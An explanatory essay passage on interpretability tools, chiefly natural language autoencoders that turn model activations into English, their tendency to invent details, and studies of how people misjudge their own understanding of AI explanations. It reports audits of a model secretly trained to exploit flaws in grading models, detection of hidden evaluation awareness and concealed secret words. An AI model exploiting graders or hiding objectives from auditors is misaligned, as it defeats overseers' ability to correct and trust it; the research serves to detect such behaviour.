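The case is harder when the full explanation is too long for a person to follow or relies on an alien concept, because the system then has to simplify. A good simplification could give her real understanding, just as other idealisations do. But to know that it is good, she has to know that the missing details don't matter for her question, and only the system can tell her that. She would understand the simplified account but have to trust the system that it is accurate.

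Whether the system itself understands the feature is a separate question. Nguyen describes several views on which the answer depends on how the system performs, how its internal states are organised, or whether its representations connect to perception and action. The engineer can learn from the system without settling this, just as she could learn the same things from a book, which doesn't understand them.

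People rely on testimony for most of what they know about science, usually assuming that somebody understands each part and could explain it to a colleague. That assumption would fail for an alien concept. A team could have excellent evidence that the feature was safe to remove even though nobody could explain why.

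## Explanations that models write about their own activations

Someone who relies on an AI system's account of a feature needs to know why the system produces that account instead of another. This is fairly clear for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a recent kind of system that puts a language model's activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". That description goes further than the training formula, which rewards a text if another network can use it to recover the activation.

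### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study, so strictly speaking, a retrained copy rather than the model itself describes the model's activations.

1. Researchers run the model on a text and record the activation h at one token in one layer.
2. They insert h into the first copy, the verbaliser, at a place in its prompt where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a text z of four or five short passages.
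3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives z but not h. It contains only the layers up to the one that produced h, and it outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Training moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the real activations. It also rewards the verbaliser with −‖h − ĥ‖², so texts that lead to better estimates become more likely.

An SAE is trained in much the same way, except that a list of active units takes the place of the English text. To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained,

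FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It works like R², with 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect recovery. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. This doesn't mean that 60% to 80% of their claims were true, because the formula compares lists of numbers and never looks at claims.

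The formula doesn't reward readable English either. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. They fixed this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the researchers first trained both copies on these guesses. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

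They also added a penalty for drifting away from the warm start's style. It is the average of

log [π(z | h) / π₀(z | h)],

where π(z | h) is the verbaliser's current probability of writing z, and π₀(z | h) is its probability just after the warm start. A garbled string that the warm-started verbaliser would almost never have written is therefore costly. The readable style comes from Claude's guesses and the penalty, so it is no evidence that the text is accurate.

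The two copies might still have developed a code hidden in ordinary sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, reordered their passages and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in what the sentences mean.

### From whole activations to single features

An NLA describes a whole activation at once. Its text about a refusal might mention the customer's tone, the topic, the likely next word and an apology, without indicating which feature carries each one. Understanding the apology feature requires a tool that can examine individual features.

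In *SAEVerbalizer*, published in August 2026, Meng, Guo and colleagues train a model to describe its own features. They add a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to output a description of the feature. The trained model can then describe features it has never encountered, without being given any passages on which those features fire.

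Meng and colleagues trained the verbaliser on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which come from example passages, and scored it by how often its answers agreed with them, although they present their approach as an improvement on descriptions that only summarise such passages. After training on 24,000 features from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the verbaliser agreed with 50.6% of 1,000 carefully selected descriptions in layer 16, and 24.5% in layer 53. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. If the verbaliser described the apology feature as "apologies", it might have learned only what a labelling model would have written. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the decoder direction relates more to what a feature does than to what makes it fire.

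### Evidence that the text is about the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some NLA texts by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the reconstructor on both versions. They then used the difference Δ between the two estimates to change the activation at that one token:

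h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had only changed what the text said about even ones. (The setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear on Anthropic's public service.)

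Many of the details in NLA texts are invented. For one passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named people and things and 24% of its claims about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could detect invented claims by deleting individual claims and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims helped reconstruction more.

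In an auditing test, NLAs helped AI agents find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had been secretly taught to exploit supposed flaws in the models that grade AI responses, and its training data included a fabricated Oxford paper that listed 52 of these flaws. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, but agents with an SAE did not do so reliably. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of strange behaviours the agents found.

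This is good evidence that NLAs are useful to an auditor, but weaker evidence that their texts describe activations. The researchers made the NLA from the altered model, whose weights already encoded the fabricated paper, so the verbaliser may have filled in the cause from what it had already learned when an activation only partly indicated it. The source of the right answer matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains, even if it might not matter to an auditor.

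### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld, who published their objection in October 2026, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a state inside a model is faithful only if the role it gives the state is the role the state really plays in producing the output.
2. To recover an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that picks out the right activation, or one close to it.
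3. A text can do this while saying nothing about the state's role, or something false.
4. Training rewards the text only for how well the activation is recovered.
5. So a high score does not show that the text is faithful.

They illustrate this with a text that says a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words about firing identify the state. The words about softening characterise it, and the reconstructor may not need them. Someone could delete them, or replace them with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and get almost the same score. An intervention could distinguish the three versions:

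| What the text says about the state | What should happen if someone removes the state |
| --- | --- |
| It fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | The text makes no prediction |
| It does so because the model is softening bad news | Refusals should become blunter |
| It does so because the model is estimating the reader's social class | Replies should vary less with the reader's apparent class |

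(The example suits a single feature better than a whole activation, which doesn't fire on anything. An NLA would be more likely to mention an apologetic reply and add that the model is softening bad news, but the argument would be the same.)

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with the Dallas experiment, in which researchers replaced a model's features for Texas with features for California. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", so it had probably used the idea of Texas to find the capital. Suppose a reconstructor recovers only the idea of Texas from both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". The two phrases would get the same score, but only the first gives a clue to how the model reached its answer.

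One could reply that words about a state's role do affect the reconstruction, since changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the estimate far enough to change the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that training reinforces such words according to where they move the estimate, not whether they are true. They interpret the deletion test the same way, saying that true claims about a passage help because they tend to lie closest to the activation, followed by related falsehoods. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the test did not assess claims about the model's reasoning.

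The argument seems sound, but it shows only that a high score doesn't guarantee that a text is true. The score can still be evidence, just as a good exam result is evidence that a student understands the subject. If true claims about a state's role usually improve the reconstruction, which is an empirical question, then a high score should raise our confidence in those claims.

### How little the score depends on the details

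So far, the experiments mostly support Šekrst and Geld, although they mainly test claims about the input. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took texts written by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and replaced single claims with false ones. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since the test often misses information known to be present. Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some wording that was false. The same wording was much less useful to an independently trained reconstructor, so the original reconstructor and the model writing the texts had evidently developed a convention specific to them.

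*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic experiment, in which Claude deliberately wrote false guesses for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal warm start, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This may be partly because Claude's false guesses still quoted the last word of each passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of the guesses about the last word reached 0.67. Naming the current word and getting the general topic right is apparently enough to identify an activation quite well.

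Reconstruction training seems good at removing words that carry no information, but much worse at correcting false words that do carry information. When Claude ended every guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 steps.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to judge competing accounts. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival account differed in one claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time (95% interval: 47.1% to 72.8%). A true paraphrase changed the reconstruction more than a one-word falsehood did.

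The 60.2% figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original claims were true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a judge model rated 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same small model as contradicted or unsupported by the source text. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and a judge could hardly do better than chance on those.

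Lek and colleagues use an example to show that a text can be informative and wrong. The source passage identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text correctly indicated that the passage was giving someone's real name, but it contained several invented names. A model that saw only the texts from the four released NLAs could pick the right continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96% of the time, although more than three quarters of the claims in those texts lacked support.

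When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of unsupported claims stayed flat on Claude, and the results perhaps differ because the open models are smaller. Lek and colleagues also tried a reward based on how well a text narrows down the whole range of activations it might describe. This kept most of the explanations' usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. But it still rewards predicting activations, so it doesn't answer the objection in principle.

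### What people say about their own reasons

Psychologists have had a similar problem with people's explanations of their own choices. In experiments on choice blindness, which Šekrst and Geld discuss, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. Researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then gave fluent reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead infer plausible causes from the context and general beliefs.

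Some kinds of self-report are more reliable than others. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between people reporting what they are already attending to and explaining why they did something, which requires further inference. People are generally more reliable at the first. By analogy, we might put more trust in an NLA explanation that a reply concerns a refused refund than in one that the model is trying to make the refusal less upsetting.

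The analogy with thinking aloud is limited because a participant reports on a process as it happens, whereas a verbaliser receives one stored list of numbers afterwards. Šekrst and Geld compare the verbaliser's reports to self-knowledge in Peter Carruthers's theory, which holds that people know their own beliefs by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. Even that comparison may be too generous, since the verbaliser learned to describe activations from another model's guesses.

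The psychologists could tell the participants' false explanations from true ones only because they had recorded the original choice.

### When there is no record to check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a high FVE as proof. They advise reading NLA texts for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming findings by other methods. This has sometimes worked well. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the NLA texts suggested the model took the user to be a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

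Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is least helpful where people most want to use NLAs, because nobody can look up whether a model secretly believes it is in a test or is hiding a goal. Checking whether a claim recurs across tokens doesn't solve the problem either, because a verbaliser with a systematic error could repeat it at every token.

Researchers can still use NLA texts to test whether a model suspects it is being evaluated without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the NLA texts indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model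 towards awareness.

Šekrst and Geld take these results to show that *some* state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. That state might be a belief, or it might just track how artificial a prompt looks. The steering result counts somewhat against the second reading, because the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt that described the model as being tested. But the state could also represent tests as a topic, since only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

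Some checks are still possible without a direct record, because a belief and a topic should have different effects. If the state is a belief that the model is being evaluated, it should be weak when a user in an ordinary conversation asks for help designing an evaluation, and changing it should affect how cautiously the model acts. These checks can refute the claim that the model has such a belief, though they can't prove it.

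Šekrst and Geld propose something similar for individual claims. A researcher would edit the words about a state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives those words no support. If it does, she can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the words imply. Even if it does, she would still have to rule out the usual alternative explanations. Šekrst and Geld also want NLA reports to list claims about roles separately, marked as hypotheses until someone tests them, and to state how often the NLA invents facts that people can check.

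Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Šekrst and Geld yet, but newer work tests NLAs on cases where researchers have planted the answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a secret word and recovered the word from most of them, though naming a hidden word is still identification rather than explanation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to testing explanation, since one of their tasks is to detect whether a hint misled the model. They reduced the number of false claims but found that long training could make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks, so a better reconstruction score is not a reliable sign even of usefulness.

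Researchers can test NLAs on beliefs they have planted in a model, though a belief that arises in ordinary training may be harder to detect. Until someone has tested this, a mention of deception in an NLA text is a good reason to investigate a model, but researchers have little reason to stop investigating just because a text doesn't mention it. In one evaluation, Opus sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but the NLA texts for the neighbouring tokens did not mention this.

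## What users learn from explanations, and what they think they learn

Felt understanding is how well people think they understand something, and demonstrated understanding is how well they do on a test of it. An auditor who reads that a feature makes a model soften bad news will probably feel that she understands the feature. Someone could test this by asking her what would happen to the model's refusals if an engineer removed the feature.

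Most experiments that compare what users learn with what they think they learn test explanations of a model's outputs, such as why it rejected a loan application, rather than of features inside the network. Their results therefore apply to feature descriptions only where the reader's task is similar.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their basic procedure:

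1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

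Participants rated their knowledge of the mechanisms higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They also overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the effect.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely reasons people overestimate their understanding. They overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a device's main parts for knowing how it works. They don't know what a complete explanation would include, so they can't tell how much theirs leaves out. And few people get much practice at explaining complicated things. A feature database makes it especially easy to mistake a name for a mechanism, because it usually gives only a feature's name.

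*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it. Similarly, an engineer who has learned that turning up the apology feature softens replies may think she knows how the feature works when she only knows how to use it.

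Researchers could easily adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to features. People who had read the description "apologies" would rate their understanding of the feature, explain how it gets its value and what later layers do with that value, and predict whether it fires on "How do you spell *sorry*?" They would then rate their understanding again.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the illusion, which psychologists have found in experts as well as novices. Keil notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that scientists may not differ much from laypeople here, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take the possibility seriously. Easy access to answers may make the illusion worse. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they know something because they could get it from a search engine or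 an AI system. A public database with a million feature descriptions could well have the same effect.

Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete. An incomplete explanation needn't create an illusion of understanding if scientists know it has gaps. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and plans before they collect data. An interpretability researcher can do something similar by writing down which sentences she expects to make a feature fire before she runs them through the model.

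### An early test with loan predictions

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI predictions produce the same illusion. Participants imagined that they were lending money through a website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of how likely the borrower was to default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction, as measured by Shapley values. These divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs:

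prediction = average + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

If the average predicted risk is 20% and one borrower's is 35%, a bad credit record might contribute +18 points and a university degree −3. These numbers explain that borrower's prediction, but they don't show how much a bad credit record would matter for someone else, because its effect may depend on the model's other inputs.

The researchers observed 40 people as they used the explanations, then ran an online study with 107 more. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. The illusion would produce this drop in confidence, but a difficult test might also shake the confidence of someone who understood the model perfectly well. To tell the difference, researchers have to measure what people can do as well as how their confidence changes.

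### Ratings, predictions and real tasks

Researchers mostly evaluate explanations for users by asking people to rate how clear or satisfying an explanation is, testing whether people can predict what the model will do, or measuring how well people perform a real task with the explanation.

Ratings are easy to collect and can show what people find familiar. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a scale with 1,440 participants, using statements such as "I can easily understand this feature". Their features are columns in a table of data, not units inside a network. A bank could use the scale to find out that its customers find "income" clear and "character" obscure. But Rossberg and colleagues state explicitly that it measures perceived understanding, not comprehension.

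Forward simulation measures one kind of demonstrated understanding by having people study explanations and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs. For the apology feature, they might read an account of its effects and predict which of two replies the model would write without the feature.

Researchers can also choose how realistic a test should be. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguish three levels, which Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*:

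- *Application-grounded* evaluation, in which domain experts use the explanations in real tasks.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation, in which people do simplified tasks.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation, in which a computer scores the explanations without any people.

Most prediction checks on feature descriptions are functionally grounded, because they use a language model as the judge. Bouchacourt and Brison's test was closer to human-grounded evaluation, because five medical experts took part but weren't using the features to find medical literature.

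In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that the easier measures did not predict how people do on real tasks. Experiments in which people predicted an AI system's decisions were a poor guide to experiments in which people made decisions with its help. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either. One likely reason is that people must study the explanation to predict a system's decision, but can accept the system's advice without reading the explanation when they make a decision themselves.

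### When an explanation is partly wrong

Users usually can't tell how faithful an explanation is. Baer and colleagues studied how much this matters by giving 200 people explanations that were correct to different degrees. Participants saw wavy lines on a graph, which an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line in class A contained a particular peak, and each line in class B contained a particular dip, hidden among random peaks and dips of similar size. Colouring highlighted the part of the line that had supposedly determined its class. There was no real AI system, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation would be.

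One group saw highlighting in the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then classified 20 more without feedback. Guessing would score 50%.

| Overlap | Average score | People who named the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
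| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the study was too small to show whether 85% overlap made a difference. Participants' sense that they understood the AI fell much less. At 70% overlap, nobody classified more than 75% of the lines correctly, yet 20 people, or 40% of the group, agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At least 16 of them had not named the right pattern, since only four people in the group had.

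People's ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with their scores when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but most of the correlations were close to zero when the explanations were less correct. Ratings were therefore a poor way to detect when an explanation had misled someone.

Even people who predicted well could not always say what they had learned. Among those given fully correct explanations, 23 people classified at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, a score that guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Only 12 of them named the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Perhaps some knew the pattern but couldn't put it into words, as may also have happened with the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero. Others may have learned to use the highlighting without forming an accurate idea of the rule. Baer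 and colleagues had only short written answers, so they couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The percentages have no obvious equivalent for features, because a description such as "apologies" can't be shifted 30% to the left. Participants also saw highlighting on every line they classified, whereas a single feature description has to cover all texts. But the gap between confidence and accuracy could easily arise with features too, because a plausible description looks much the same whether or not it is accurate.

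### Which algorithms people can predict

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, ran an experiment that is closer to reading a feature's top passages. They showed 1,250 people political posts from a social media site, with the posts an unnamed algorithm ranked highest at the top of the list and some it ranked very low at the bottom. After some practice with feedback, participants saw pairs of new posts and predicted which the algorithm would rank higher. The study covered 25 algorithms, with about 50 people for each.

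Popowski and colleagues predicted that people would succeed if and only if an algorithm met three conditions:

- It is *available*: it uses a concept that readily comes to mind in the situation.
- It is *compact*: people can think of it as a single idea.
- It is *aligned*: people apply the concept in the same way as the algorithm does.

Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other 20. They scored 79.6% on the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6% on the easiest in the second.

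The complexity of a ranking had surprisingly little effect on how well people did. They did well on a ranking by writing quality, even though the quality scores came from GPT-4o, a large language model. They did little better than chance on a ranking by the proportion of punctuation marks that were commas, even though a few lines of code could compute it.

The theory is partly true by definition, since someone who has found the right concept and applies it exactly as the algorithm does will predict correctly. The more informative result is that people rarely found a simple rule they had no reason to expect, even after seeing examples from both ends of the ranking.

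This result probably carries over well to features, because a feature also gives each text a value and researchers also try to work out the rule from texts with high values. The feature for words that begin with "sta" is like the comma ranking: its rule is simple but unlikely to occur to most readers. A description can solve that problem by stating the rule, but it can't make a feature aligned. Everyone who reads "references to coffee" understands the concept, but few would expect the feature to fire on "coffin".

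### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also draw conclusions from an accurate explanation that it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations in turn for one applicant: a chart of how much each input contributed to the score, the smallest changes that would have led to a better result, and curves showing how the score would change if a single input changed.

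Participants rarely noticed that no single explanation could answer all of the interviewers' questions. All nine used the size or shape of the curves to judge which inputs had mattered most, but the curves show what would happen if an input changed, not how much its present value contributed. When the researchers displayed all three explanations together, participants often relied on a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed.

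Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, showing each person either the chart or the curves. Each person answered ten questions, six of which had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation". One group had only the explanation. A second group first questioned a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation didn't cover, and a third used one that also supplied another explanation to fill the gap. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test.

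| What people had before the test | Correct "cannot tell" answers, chart | Correct "cannot tell" answers, curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also filled the gaps | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The improvement looks real, because people who saw the chart also scored higher on the questions answerable from it, at about 80% compared with 67.6% for people who had no chatbot. Learning from the chatbots to answer "cannot tell" more often would not have raised those scores. Some of the improvement may be due to the extra time they spent on the material.

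The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, although they differed greatly in their ability to recognise the explanations' limits. Among people who saw the chart, those who had learned only about its limits rated it as less detailed than those who had received no warning. A designer who wanted high ratings might have removed the warnings that helped people recognise the limits.

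Of all these findings, this is probably the one that applies most directly to features. Feature descriptions are very short, so readers have a lot to fill in. Suppose that a labelling model wrote "apologies" after reading only a feature's top passages:

| What a reader might want to know | Can the description tell her? |
| --- | --- |
| What do the texts with the strongest firings have in common? | Yes, if it is accurate |
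| Does the feature fire on every apology? | No |
| Is it the model's only feature for apologies? | No |
| Will refusals become blunter if someone removes it? | No |
| Does it fire because the model regrets something? | No |

Researchers could turn these into test questions with "cannot tell from this description" as an option. Interpretability researchers might do better than the participants in Xuan and colleagues' studies, who were mostly laypeople. But Chromik and colleagues mention an earlier study in which even data scientists and engineers took the output of interpretability tools at face value.

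### People who work with features

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the most demanding test of feature users so far. The audited model, like the one in the auditing test of NLAs, had secretly learned to exploit the models that grade AI responses. Four teams of researchers tried to discover its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed.

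This exercise tested demonstrated understanding on a realistic task, since the organisers knew the answer and a team could not succeed merely by finding its own theory convincing. However, the teams with SAEs could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. To measure that, the organisers would need to compare several teams whose access differed only in whether they had an SAE. A feature could also help a team without anyone understanding it, for instance if a badly labelled feature happened to fire on a revealing document.

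Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, observed more everyday work. They built a tool for exploring the features of a model that sorts news articles into four topics. The tool can rank the 6,144 features by how often the model makes a particular mistake on articles that activate them, which helps users decide which features to look at. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs each used the tool for 30 minutes.

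The students liked the rankings but wanted to read whole articles instead of short snippets. When a feature fired mainly on articles where the model's predicted topic differed from the official one, a snippet was sometimes too short to show which topic was wrong. The rest of an article can also affect whether a feature fires, so copying a snippet into the tool's test box might give a different result. Some features made no sense to the students, or behaved in ways they couldn't reproduce.

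Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to know whether the tool was easy to use and how to improve it. They did not test what the students had learned about the features, and they acknowledge that users need better ways to check their own interpretations. Even so, the test box seems valuable. If a student expects her sentence to make a feature fire and it doesn't, she has found a gap in her understanding that she might never have noticed by reading more examples.

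### How the standard depends on the user

People want explanations for different reasons. Xuan and colleagues note that clinicians may want the reasons for a particular case as well as broader information about a model, whereas other users may want to know what action to take. Rossberg and colleagues cite research in which users cared more about understanding a model's inputs than its internal workings. Four people with an interest in the apology feature might need quite different things:

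| User | What she wants to know | A suitable test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | How the feature gets its value and what the model uses it for | Can she predict the results of new interventions? |
| Auditor | Whether the feature is involved in any harmful behaviour, however rare | Can she find a problem that someone else has planted? |
| Customer service manager | Whether the feature picks out replies that her staff would call apologies | Does it agree with her staff on new replies? |
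| Customer | Why the company refused her request and what she can do about it | Can she take a step that changes the result? |

The same description of a feature can be good enough for one user and not for another. Suppose a chatbot's feature is described as firing on apologies, and 9,500 of the 10,000 replies it fires on are apologies. A manager could use the feature to estimate how often the chatbot apologises, because 500 errors won't change her estimate much. An auditor can't ignore the 500, since they may include the cases she is looking for. A customer probably doesn't need to hear about the feature at all.

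### Whether usefulness settles the matter

One could conclude that usefulness to its user is all that makes an explanation good. This view has considerable merit because it explains why the manager and the auditor can reasonably judge the same description differently, and it discourages researchers from adding details that nobody needs.

One difficulty for the view is that people may not always know what is useful to them. They did in Xuan and colleagues' study, where participants gave higher usefulness ratings to the chatbot that helped them more. But many of Baer and colleagues' participants felt that they understood the AI when they could barely predict it, and they could have sincerely recommended the explanation to others. Anyone who defends the view should therefore appeal to what an explanation enables people to do, not to how satisfied they are.

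An explanation that helps people can still be false. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, 8% of participants made at least 80% of their predictions correctly with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes alone, many people thought it also used retweets, replies or views. Popular posts tend to have plenty of all of these, so the mistake led to few wrong predictions. But if a campaign asked its supporters to share its posts without liking them, someone who thought the algorithm counted retweets would make bad predictions, and she would have had no reason to expect this from her earlier success.

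A defender of the view could reply that her theory was never very useful, because it failed as soon as conditions changed. Truth would then matter because true explanations stay useful in more situations. This position is reasonable, but it no longer avoids the question of truth, since nobody can test an explanation in every future situation.

The user's purpose determines which questions an explanation has to answer and how precise the answers must be, but not whether they are true. Suppose the company tells the disappointed customer that the chatbot said "unfortunately" because it was trying to spare her feelings. If the model was only reproducing a stock phrase, this explanation is false, even if she is satisfied with it and has no further use for the information.
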